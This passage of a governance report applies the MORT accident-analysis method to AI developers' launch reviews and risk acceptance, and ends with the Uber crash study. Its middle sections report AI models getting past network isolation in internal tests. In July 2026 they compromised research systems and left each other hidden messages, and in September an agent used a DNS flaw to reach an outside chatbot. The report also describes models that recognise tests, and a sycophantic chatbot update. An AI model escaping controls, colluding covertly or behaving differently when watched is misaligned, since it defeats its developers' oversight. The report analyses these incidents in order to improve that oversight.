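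| Were open items closed? (SD2-b5) | The testers' doubts remained when the update went live | Red |
| Were tolerable risks defined? (MB3-b1) | Staff had discussed sycophancy, but the launch process had no measure of it to set a limit on | Red |
| Was there a change analysis? (MB3-c4) | Staff tested the changes separately and then together, but it is unclear whether anyone studied how they would interact | Blue |
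| Did managers compare alternatives? (MB3-c7) | OpenAI mentions only launching the update or withholding it | Blue |
| Did they follow the order of preference? (MB3-c8) | The update weakened a design safeguard, but it is unclear whether anyone knew | Blue |
| Was there an independent review? (MB3-b16) | The expert testers were employees, and it is unclear who else reviewed the update | Blue |
| Was there a fast way to correct an urgent problem? (MB3-b19) | OpenAI changed the prompt on Sunday night and began the rollback on Monday | Green |

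The green mark for following the procedure rests on OpenAI's word, and an investigator with access would check it against the test records.

The red mark for the criteria is the best supported. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no launch test for whether the model followed it. The investigator can therefore judge the criteria against a standard that existed before the event.

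The mark for open items is more debatable. "Slightly off" is a vague complaint, and OpenAI considered it before launching. But its reason for going ahead did not address the complaint, since users can like a model that has something wrong with it. OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples and looked for a pattern. The investigator should also find out how often testers had similar doubts about earlier updates. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within a year. If testers had found most of them slightly off and those launches had gone well, launching despite the doubts in April would have been a normal decision and a weaker explanation of the failure.

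Change analysis stays blue because OpenAI did test the combined model. It could not have tested every combination of changes in a large update, since even ten changes can form 1,013 different groups of two or more. A change analysis would narrow the search by starting from what each change is likely to affect. If a new reward signal competes with an old one, reviewers would naturally ask what the old signal was preventing.

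#### Would a sycophancy test have stopped the launch?

Users noticed the fault within days, so it was probably common enough for a suitable test to find. But finding it might not have stopped the launch. OpenAI already had tests for hallucination (inventing facts) and deception, which it used more to track progress than to block launches. If it had used a sycophancy test the same way, managers could have weighed a bad score against the happy users in the trial, as they did with the testers' doubts. To prevent the failure, OpenAI needed both a test and a rule that a bad result would stop the launch.

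OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, and to block launches on qualitative evidence even when user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models earlier and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The company had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be minor, but it concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

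On paper, these promises cover all three red boxes. But OpenAI promised to "explicitly approve" a model's behaviour before each launch without naming the person or group that would do so. An investigator needs to know who makes the final decision to judge whether they had the skill, experience and authority to make it.

### A model has no single start-up

A language model goes into use in stages, whereas a factory usually has an identifiable moment when someone starts the machinery. The developer trains the model, gives it to employees, then to a few customers, and then to everyone. A few weeks later, an update starts the process again. MORT investigators need to decide which of these stages required a readiness review.

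One answer is to treat each increase in what a model can reach, or in how many people it can affect, as a start-up. By this rule, the GPT-4o trial was itself a start-up, because it involved real users who could be harmed. OpenAI seems to have reached a similar view. It resolved to give expert testing more weight before making a model available to *any* users, which would include those in a trial.

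Releasing a product in stages is a safeguard that few factories have. In April 2025, OpenAI expanded an update from a small trial to all its users in two days, and recognised the problem with it two days later. If the company had stopped at 1% of users over the weekend, the update could have reached at most about five million people instead of 500 million. Such a pause helps only if staff look for the right signs. The first users had liked the model, so a longer trial that measured only approval might have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

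Frequent updates cause another problem because changes that each look harmless can add up. For example, a developer might block any update that makes its chatbot flatter users over 5% more often than the previous version did. Ten updates that each raise the rate by 4% would all pass, but the chatbot would end up flattering users 48% more often than at the start (1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.48). A sound change analysis would also compare each update with an older version that had passed a full review.

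Change analysis is even harder to apply to retraining. Knox and Eicher advise tracing a change upwards until nothing more has changed, which works for a line in Grok's prompt. But retraining may change millions of a model's internal numbers at once, and none of them corresponds neatly to a trait such as flattery. The reviewer has to treat the whole model as changed and compare its behaviour with the earlier version's, so the quality of the behavioural tests matters much more than it would for a machine with a replaced part.

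A full review before every correction to a prompt would be impractical. In the U.S. Department of Energy's *Planning and conduct of Operational Readiness Reviews (ORR)*, a standard for starting up nuclear facilities, reviewers choose the type of review and match its breadth and depth to the facility's history, hazards and complexity. An AI developer could do the same, with a short check for a spelling correction and a full review for a new reward signal. The difficulty is that someone has to judge the hazard before the review, and OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be "fairly subtle". It would be safer to base the depth of the review on what changed, such as the training method, than on the size of the effect the team expects.

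Knox and Eicher also want an organisation to be able to bypass the usual delays when a hazard is urgent. OpenAI did this when it rewrote the prompt on Sunday night. Emergency changes are also risky because people make them quickly and test them less, so the organisation should review them properly once the danger has passed.

### When the danger comes before the launch

In 2026, the most serious launch decision was sometimes whether to start training or testing a model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. A review just before public release would come too late for these risks.

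OpenAI learned in July 2026 that a review required only before release can miss risks from internal models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's safety measures, describes how OpenAI models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet during an internal cybersecurity test. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so such a review would never have applied to it.

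The models reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. They also left messages for each other in files they wrote to it, though OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate. A MORT investigator would ask whether anyone had reviewed the test environment for readiness, including what a capable model could do with that service, since checking only whether the service worked would have missed the danger.

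A smaller failure followed on September 20. An agent working on a training task used a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking.

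OpenAI had already tightened its research systems after the July incident, so the fifth readiness question applies again to the September case. An investigator would want the list of follow-up actions and the status of each on September 20. If fixing this flaw was on the list but nobody had done it, the follow-up was inadequate. If nobody had found the flaw, the review's criteria or the reviewers' methods were at fault. The public account does not show which happened, so the box stays blue.

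Since then, OpenAI has built a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The 35-second limit is a useful readiness criterion because staff can test it before training starts. But it doesn't include the time before the order, and if most of the delay in September came from people deciding what to do, a faster shutdown would have saved little time. To reduce that part of the delay, OpenAI's monitors now stop a job automatically if they detect that a model has reached the internet.

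### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI checks |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no internet connection | Whether teams of its strongest models can break the isolation |
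| Staff use | The internet, staff messages, source code and internal systems | Whether the model tries to get round security limits, how it behaves in replays of past coding work, and how easily monitors can follow it |
| Public release | Large numbers of users, some of them malicious | Wider safety tests, automated attacks and alerts from staff use, plus outside testing for the most capable models |

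OpenAI's review process fits MORT well. The company treats the move from research to staff use as a large change in risk, because a model's actions can then directly affect the company's own systems. It set the review points in advance, and the review covers barriers as well as the model. Replaying past work resembles the "dry run" that Knox and Eicher recommend before start-up.

Unlike factory machinery, some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this "eval-awareness" alongside the question of whether test results hold in real use. A reviewer therefore needs some evidence that the model did not detect that the dry run was a test, or the result could be misleading.

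The company's approach during research also tests MORT's order of preference, which puts design before safety devices. OpenAI writes that at the research stage it cannot yet rely on alignment alone (training a model to behave as its developer intends) to prevent harm. It depends mainly on isolation and monitoring, which resemble safety devices. However, Knox and Eicher count limiting the available energy to what a task requires as part of design, and withholding an internet connection is a close equivalent. Their order still works if "design" includes what a model can reach as well as what it has learned.

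OpenAI has set some of its risk limits in advance. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, regardless of release plans. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time. It had concluded that Astra, if suitably equipped, could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human guidance.

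These limits improve on April 2025, when OpenAI had no launch measure for sycophancy. They still require judgement about which safeguards are "sufficient". They also concern severe harm, so an investigator can't assume that a change in a chatbot's personality would receive the same review as a model with dangerous cyber skills.

Training may soon need a similar check. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to prepare structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, though OpenAI admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. This would extend Nertney's idea from the start of operation to the start of training.

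#### Who reviews and who decides

An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The framework identifies who decides more clearly than the GPT-4o account, which uses "we", at least for the risks the framework covers.

The review's independence is less clear. The advisory group is made up of leaders from across OpenAI, and some could lead teams that want the launch to go ahead. According to 日本時事新聞, the group may check decisions at each stage, which suggests that it does not examine all of them. An investigator should find out whether the group reviewed the launch in question, whether its members had a stake in the result, and whether leaders gave written reasons if they rejected its advice.

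The investigator should also check the scope of the rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under California's law and the EU AI Act, applies to models released outside the company. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks from models getting around oversight. OpenAI's stage reviews go further. If a model caused harm during staff use, the company might have broken its own review procedure without departing from the framework it wrote for regulators, so the investigator should record which of the two was the standard.

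### Reviews at other developers

Developers' policies share several of these features. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares policies including Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's, lists set times for evaluations (such as during training, before deployment and afterwards), conditions for halting development, and plans for internal and external oversight. METR stresses that each policy reflects a different approach to risk, so an investigator shouldn't judge Anthropic or Google DeepMind by OpenAI's three stages.

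An investigator should establish what the company meant by "deployment" at the time, before deciding whether anyone skipped a review. If a policy requires tests before deployment and the company counts only public release, employees could use a powerful model for months before the tests without breaching the policy, but the same conduct would be a breach if the company also counts staff use.

Readers also can't tell from a written policy whether people followed the procedure or whether the decision-makers were competent. At Anthropic, METR's embedded evaluators are better placed to judge this than any outside reader.

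Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (August 2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had to navigate a voluntary US government review whose details were not public. Government reviewers could provide the independence that an internal group lacks. But an outside investigator who doesn't know their criteria, when they see a model, or what happens if they object would have to leave the box for independent review blue.

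## When a risk counts as accepted by management

A readiness review can end with known weaknesses still in the model. If one of them later hurts someone, the investigator has to decide whether managers had accepted the risk. If they had, the risk moves to the R branch. Otherwise, it remains an oversight.

### The test for an assumed risk

Knox and Eicher set the test as a group of questions. A risk counts as assumed only if the answer to all of them is yes:

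1. Is it a specific, named event?
2. Did someone analyse it and, where possible, calculate its size?
3. Did someone make a specific decision to assume it?
4. Had management given that person the authority to do so?

"The chatbot may make mistakes" fails the first question because it would cover almost any accident. "The chatbot tells a heart patient to stop taking a prescribed medicine" passes because an investigator can check whether that is what happened.

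The risk also has to be of one of three kinds:

- It is tolerably small, because it seldom happens or does little harm.
- It is severe, but nobody can eliminate it. A hurricane is the manual's example.
- Correcting it would cost too much, weighed against the harm it could do.

A tight deadline is not on this list, and neither is a competitor's launch.

All four answers matter. OpenAI explicitly decided to launch the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, but the decision fails the first question because the launch review had not identified sycophancy as the risk.

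Managers can understand a risk fully and still be wrong to accept it. The risk still counts as accepted, but the investigator can mark the managers' limits on tolerable risk (MB3-b1) as less than adequate (LTA). Under the risk assessment system (MA3), the investigator also checks whether managers had the information they needed to judge the residual risk, the risk that remains once every safeguard is in place.

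### Delay, silence and ignorance

Suppose an engineer discovers that a chatbot's filter works badly in Welsh, and their manager postpones the repair until the next quarter. Under supervision (SD5-c5), the investigator asks whether the manager had the authority to take a risk of that size on the company's behalf, and whether there was a precedent for it. The investigator also records why the manager waited. Knox and Eicher list budget, time and limited authority to stop the process as possible reasons. The delay counts as an assumed risk only if it passes the full test.

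Two other passages in the manual look more lenient. The passage on the list of priority problems that managers should keep (SD1-b11) treats any delay for budget reasons as "an assumed risk for the present". The other (MA2-a8) does the same for a delay that management knows about and that is necessary in practice. Read alone, the first would let a company turn any neglected repair into an accepted risk by refusing to pay for it. The stricter wording should prevail, because the manual's definition of assumed risks excludes any that nobody has analysed. The phrase "for the present" is still useful because it limits how long an acceptance lasts, so a manager who accepted the Welsh problem until the end of March has not accepted it for April.

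If the engineer reports the problem to a vice-president who never replies, nobody has accepted the risk. Under referred risk response (SD6-a6), higher management has a duty to respond to risks that lower levels refer to it. The investigator checks for an established system that analyses these reports and acts on them in good time, with a faster route for imminent dangers. The investigator marks this box red because the message went unanswered, even if the engineer did everything right.

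Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has part of such a system. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, and have a choice of recipients. The company promises to investigate promptly and to update its board every quarter. These rules cover only breaches, so an engineer who thinks a risk is too high even though everyone has followed the policy would need another route to a decision.

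If nobody at the company knew about the Welsh problem, nobody could have accepted it. Optional safeguards can create a less obvious gap. According to Knox and Eicher, failure to use a control that was recommended but not mandatory is either an assumed risk or a fault in the management system. If a developer lets product teams decline a filter that its safety team recommends, it should be able to show who accepted the consequences of that choice.

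### Ten million conversations a day

An invented example shows what a proper acceptance would involve. A chatbot holds ten million conversations a day, and one in a million produces advice that could seriously injure someone. A classifier, software that checks each answer, stops 95% of that advice.

- 10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 harmful answers a day
- 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 a day that reach users
- 0.5 × 365 ≈ 180 a year

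The residual risk is therefore about 180 harmful answers a year, or one in every 20 million conversations. The second figure sounds much smaller, so whoever accepts the risk should see both.

Of the three permitted grounds for accepting the risk, only cost plausibly applies here. The developer can hardly call 180 dangerous answers tolerably few unless it had set a limit beforehand, and it could eliminate the risk by withdrawing the chatbot. Suppose a second classifier would halve the remaining harm for $2 million a year. If one dangerous answer in 1,000 leads to a death, the classifier would prevent about 0.09 deaths a year, at around $22 million each. US federal agencies commonly value preventing a death at somewhat more than $10 million, so on deaths alone the developer could reasonably call the classifier too expensive. If one answer in 100 leads to a death, the cost falls to about $2.2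 million per death prevented, and that argument no longer holds. Whether cost justifies accepting the risk can therefore depend on how often dangerous answers lead to deaths, which the developer may never have estimated.

The 95% catch rate is also uncertain. If it comes from a test in which the classifier caught 190 of 200 harmful answers, the true rate could plausibly be between 91% and 97%. The yearly total would then be between about 110 and 330, and a manager who saw only the figure of 180 has not knowingly accepted the higher number.

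Knox and Eicher's chart implies that more serious risks need acceptance from more senior managers, though they do not say which job titles can accept which risks. If a worksite is far from its medical services, top management has to be the one to accept that risk. A supervisor with properly delegated authority may decide that a low-hazard task needs no safety analysis. By that standard, a product manager might accept a risk of minor injuries, but the chief executive or the board should decide whether to accept a risk of deaths.

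Small accepted risks can also add up to a total that nobody has decided is tolerable. For example, six product managers who are each allowed to accept 200 harmful answers a year could together accept 1,200. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* suggests checklists for this kind of routine decision, so that lower levels can evaluate risks consistently, but somebody above them still has to track the total.

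The following record would satisfy the test for the milder version of the example, in which one harmful answer in 1,000 leads to a death.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The chatbot gives advice that could seriously injure someone, and the classifier lets it through |
| Size | About 180 a year, with a plausible range of 110 to 330 |
| Evidence | The tests behind the two rates and the estimate of deaths |
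| Reason | A second classifier would cost about $22 million for each death prevented |
| Decision | The name of the person who accepted the risk, the date, and the options they rejected |
| Authority | The company rule that lets this person accept a risk of this size |
| Limits | The acceptance ends after six months, or earlier if use passes 12 million conversations a day |

The last row adds to Knox and Eicher's test because, without it, an old approval could cover a much larger product. At 20 million conversations a day, about 365 harmful answers would reach users each year.

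After an accident, the investigator compares the record with what happened. If the classifier was running normally and missed the answer, the event belongs in the R branch. If someone had switched the classifier off for a week, about 70 harmful answers would have reached users instead of three or four. The event would remain an oversight because nobody accepted that higher risk.

### What the developers' rules require

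The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which both companies have signed.

| Rules | Who decides | On what evidence | How a rival's conduct counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy | A Risk Report every three to six months | It can help justify going ahead, or oblige Anthropic to delay |
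| OpenAI | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, on the advice of an internal safety group | Reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards | It can justify weaker safeguards, under set conditions |
| EU Code | The company, which has to describe how it decided | Risk tiers set in advance, a safety margin and a written justification | The test concerns the risks from the company's own model |

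#### Anthropic

An investigator could easily find out who has authority at Anthropic, and would also find fairly specific evidence about the risks. For each threat, a Risk Report has to describe the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes named claims, including that expected harm from known misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) is low, and that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere and is still unknown to the company is "very unlikely". MORT requires a calculation only where one is possible, so a risk described in words can still count as accepted. The investigator should find out what "very unlikely" meant to the people who signed.

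Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each release. Once it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. A report written after the decision can explain it but cannot prove that anyone accepted the risk beforehand. To prove that, an investigator would need the internal approval, which is one of the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties under the policy.

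Anthropic's policy also used to contain a firmer limit. Its first version, in 2023, matched levels of capability with required safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic had to apply these rules in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. A later edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required it either to show that a model was far enough from the thresholds for the existing ASL-2 safeguards or to use the stricter ASL-3 ones. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it adopted the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, although it had not concluded that the model crossed a threshold.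 In MORT terms, the company had named a risk it could not measure well and added safeguards before accepting what remained, following the manual's order of preference.

The policy's change log shows that eight days earlier, on May 14, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model, from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It reasoned that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and that the few employees capable of theft did not significantly change the risk. This is close to a textbook assumed risk, because it is specific, reasoned and dated. But because Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it, the investigator would ask when staff did the analysis and whether the company could have met the broader standard in time. If it could not, the real reason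 was cost or delay, and the record should include that reason.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and withdrew the unconditional promise to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic explains that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

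In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accepts that what Anthropic will do and what it wants everyone to have to do can be separate lists. But he would expect Anthropic to try very hard to do at least what is on the second list, and he does not think the new policy will cause that.

Under the old promise, an executive who accepted the risk of going ahead without adequate safeguards would have breached the policy. Under the rewrite, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can accept a high risk if they explain why. If their case depends heavily on "marginal risk", meaning that Anthropic adds little to the danger rivals already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The trust appoints some of Anthropic's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company. A MORT investigator is therefore more likely than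 before to count a harmful launch as an assumed risk, even though the launch is no safer.

#### Can a rival's risk justify one's own?

None of MORT's three kinds of acceptable risk fits the marginal argument well. The closest is a risk that nobody can eliminate, such as a hurricane, but each developer can remove its own contribution to the risk.

Suppose five developers each create an independent 1% chance of a catastrophe in a given year. The combined chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. If one developer stops, it falls to 3.9%. Each developer can truthfully say that most of the risk would remain if it stopped, but if all five continue for that reason, the risk stays at 4.9%.

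Anthropic would reply that the contributions are not independent. If the developer that stops also does the research that makes the others safer, its departure might raise their risk from 1% to 1.3% each, and the total would be 5.1%. This is possible, but it depends on the company's estimate of its own importance, which it has a strong incentive to overstate. Anthropic partly acknowledges this problem in its rules. When the argument matters, it has to compare rivals' models and safeguards in its report, admit the absolute level of risk, and describe what it did to seek regulation.

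Competitors' conduct can also tighten Anthropic's obligations. These stricter obligations apply to "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it has to delay its own model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it has to match their protection or delay its model. Both obligations depend on evidence about what other companies keep secret, so an investigator may find that neither ever applied.

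Anthropic can still choose to pause when it isn't obliged to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company had halted the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Derek Johnson, 2026) reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. Delaying a launch keeps the public away from a hazard, unlike delaying a repair, which leaves people exposed to it. But the announcement concerned general release, so if staff use the model in the meantime, someone has to accept that risk separately.

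#### OpenAI and the EU Code

OpenAI's framework comes closest to MORT's wording because it makes the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, responsible for accepting residual risks. An investigator would only need to find the decision and, if a designee made it, the designation.

The framework lets OpenAI lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a system with similarly dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition is weak if the rival has almost no safeguards. The condition about overall risk is stronger, but it too considers only how much risk the change would add to what already exists.

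These rules may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. Investigators should note that figure, because a company that has accepted a 20% increase for one safeguard would need a good reason to call a much cheaper one too expensive.

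*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denied. A chief executive's signature is weaker evidence that management accepted the risk if the people who should have analysed it had moved to other work, so the investigator would need to establish who did the analysis at the time.

Under the EU Code, a signatory can continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it determines that the model's systemic risks, meaning large-scale ones such as help with biological weapons, are acceptable. It normally has to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. It also has to leave a safety margin for uncertainty. In its report to the EU's AI Office, the signatory describes how it reached its decision, justifies it, and states the conditions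 under which the justification would no longer hold. Those conditions serve the same purpose as the "limits" row in the invented record.

A company that followed the Code carefully would produce most of what a MORT investigator needs. But the Code leaves each company to propose which risks are acceptable, so two signatories could accept very different risks and both have complete records.

### Can anyone accept a risk that nobody foresaw?

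Developers might object that the test is unfair to them because a new model can have abilities that its makers did not expect. Nobody can accept the risk from an ability that nobody can name in advance, so every surprise will count as an oversight under MORT. OpenAI makes a related point about safety cases, which it expects to be hard to make rigorous because of the "emergent complexity" at each new level of capability.

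The objection is right about the classification, since the tree has no third place for unknown risks. But placing an unknown risk on the left of the tree does not make every box there red. The manual describes a safe system as one that keeps all *identifiable* hazardous events at an acceptable level. If the developer searched competently for dangerous abilities and had no warning, the boxes for research and hazard analysis should be green.

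The AND gate at the top of the tree requires a failure in both the S and M branches, so the chart has no box for an accident that was unforeseen despite an adequate search. An investigator may still have to report that finding.

Such cases are probably rarer than developers would like, because people can often anticipate an event without knowing how it will happen. Before its models reached the internet in July 2026, OpenAI had built controls to keep them offline, so it had clearly considered that they might escape, even if it did not foresee how. The investigator can reasonably ask who accepted the risk that those controls would fail, and how likely they thought failure was.

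Testing can help set an upper limit on that chance. If 3,000 realistic tests produce no escape, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000, since a higher rate would have produced at least one escape with about 95% probability. At that rate, a model that performs a million tasks a day could still escape up to 1,000 times a day. A manager can accept or reject such a limit without knowing the mechanism. The limit holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model does not recognise them as tests. Anthropic lists such recognition among the limitations of its August report, along with the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

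An assumed risk must be a specific event. Otherwise, a developer could write "the model may have unknown dangerous capabilities" in its records, accept that, and count every later surprise as an assumed risk. "A model in internal use sabotages our code without the monitors noticing" is specific enough, because it describes what would happen and which safeguard would have to fail.

The word "oversight" is still unfair to a developer that looked hard and found nothing. But counting unknown risks as accepted would be worse, because the developer that looked least would then have the most accepted risks.

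### Risks that fall on the public

The harder objection is to the fourth part of the test, in which management delegates the power to accept a risk. The people a dangerous model would harm are mostly outside the company. They have not consented to let managers accept that risk for them, so managers cannot delegate the power to do so.

Johnson wrote MORT for a government agency whose managers could also accept risks on behalf of people who lived near a reactor. Those managers worked under laws that an elected Congress had passed, whereas a private developer's authority comes from its owners. Knox and Eicher do mention the public in a few places. Under the M branch, for example, the investigator asks whether the overall programme will be "as advertised" to the customer and the public. That question would catch a company that promised one level of safety and accepted another, but a company that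 accurately announced a terrible risk could still pass.

Societies routinely let some people impose risks on others without asking each person affected, as when they license cars, usually within limits set by law and with compensation for those who get hurt. This precedent is a fair defense of imposing ordinary risks, since a user who receives bad medical advice from an AI product can choose another product and may be able to sue. It is much less convincing for a catastrophe, which could harm people who never used the product and leave nobody able to compensate them.

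Cost is the clearest example of why it matters who decides. In the more dangerous version of the invented example, one harmful answer in 100 leads to a death, and a second classifier would prevent about 0.9 deaths a year for $2 million. If the company expects to pay $1 million in damages for each death, the classifier saves it only about $0.9 million. The company would therefore lose money by adding the classifier, even though preventing those deaths is worth far more than $2 million to the public. The manual weighs the expense against "the risk consequences", and this wording supports counting everyone's losses. An investigator should therefore reject an acceptance that counted only the company's losses.

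Anthropic goes further than this wording requires, because its reports must weigh risks against benefits to the world. The trust also gives some power to people who do not profit from a launch. But the company still estimates the benefits itself, and the public has no vote on the trust. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, describe a public statement about Anthropic's risk-taking that appeared the day before the company's November IPO, which raised more than $81 billion. The Center for AI Safety, which publishes the newsletter, led the statement, and more than 1,000 people signed it. The signatures make it difficult to argue that the public has silently agreed to the risk, though they do not establish that the risk is too high. Silence would not count as acceptance inside the company either.

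An investigator can repair MORT for this purpose by adding two entries to the record of each assumed risk: who would bear the harm, and what law or public body allowed the company to impose it on them. For many of the risks in developers' frameworks, the second entry would currently be blank or name a voluntary code. The investigator can then report that the company accepted the risk without implying that anyone else did.

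## The MORT study of the 2018 Uber crash and other attempts on AI

Federal investigators left an unusually full public record of the 2018 crash in Tempe, based on the car's data, the company's policies and interviews with its staff. So readers can check the MORT study by Appicharla, a systems engineer in Britain, against the evidence he used.

### The crash

The fullest account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). On the evening of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV controlled by driving software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was approaching at about 45 mph. One Uber operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but her phone was streaming a television show.

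| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looked down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looked down |
| 1.5 | Changed to "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Looked down |
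| 1.2 | Changed back to "bicycle", recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second | Looked up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow down gradually | Watched the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Started to steer |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it also discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an "other" object would stay still. Its designers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

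They had also restricted how the software could brake. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², the software waited one second in case the alarm was false, and did not alert the operator. After that second, it braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. If a collision was unavoidable, it slowed the car gradually and left any further action to the operator.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the one-second pause alone would have helped little, because the design's other limits mattered more. When the pause began, the car was travelling at 43 mph (19.3 m/s) and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have slowed it to √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s, or 18 mph, by that point, instead of 39 mph. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and within that limit the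 car would still have arrived at 30 to 35 mph.

A small delay in the car's arrival could have saved Herzberg. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) cites a police calculation that she needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to clear the car, which takes about half a second.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path, and its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation,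 tested the standard car on a closed course using a motorised dummy with a bicycle, and also found that it either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car about five months before the crash. That employee used to sit in the passenger seat and record unusual events on a laptop. Uber decided that a new tablet made recording simple enough for the operator in the driver's seat to do alone, which let the company run more cars. On the night of the crash, the operator looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the impact, but its records show that she had not.

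The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and blamed Uber's contributing failures on an inadequate safety culture. The other factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

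### How Appicharla approached it

Appicharla wrote his study for a 2024 conference of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE). The study's cover page gives a publication date of July 2026. He worked alone, from public documents.

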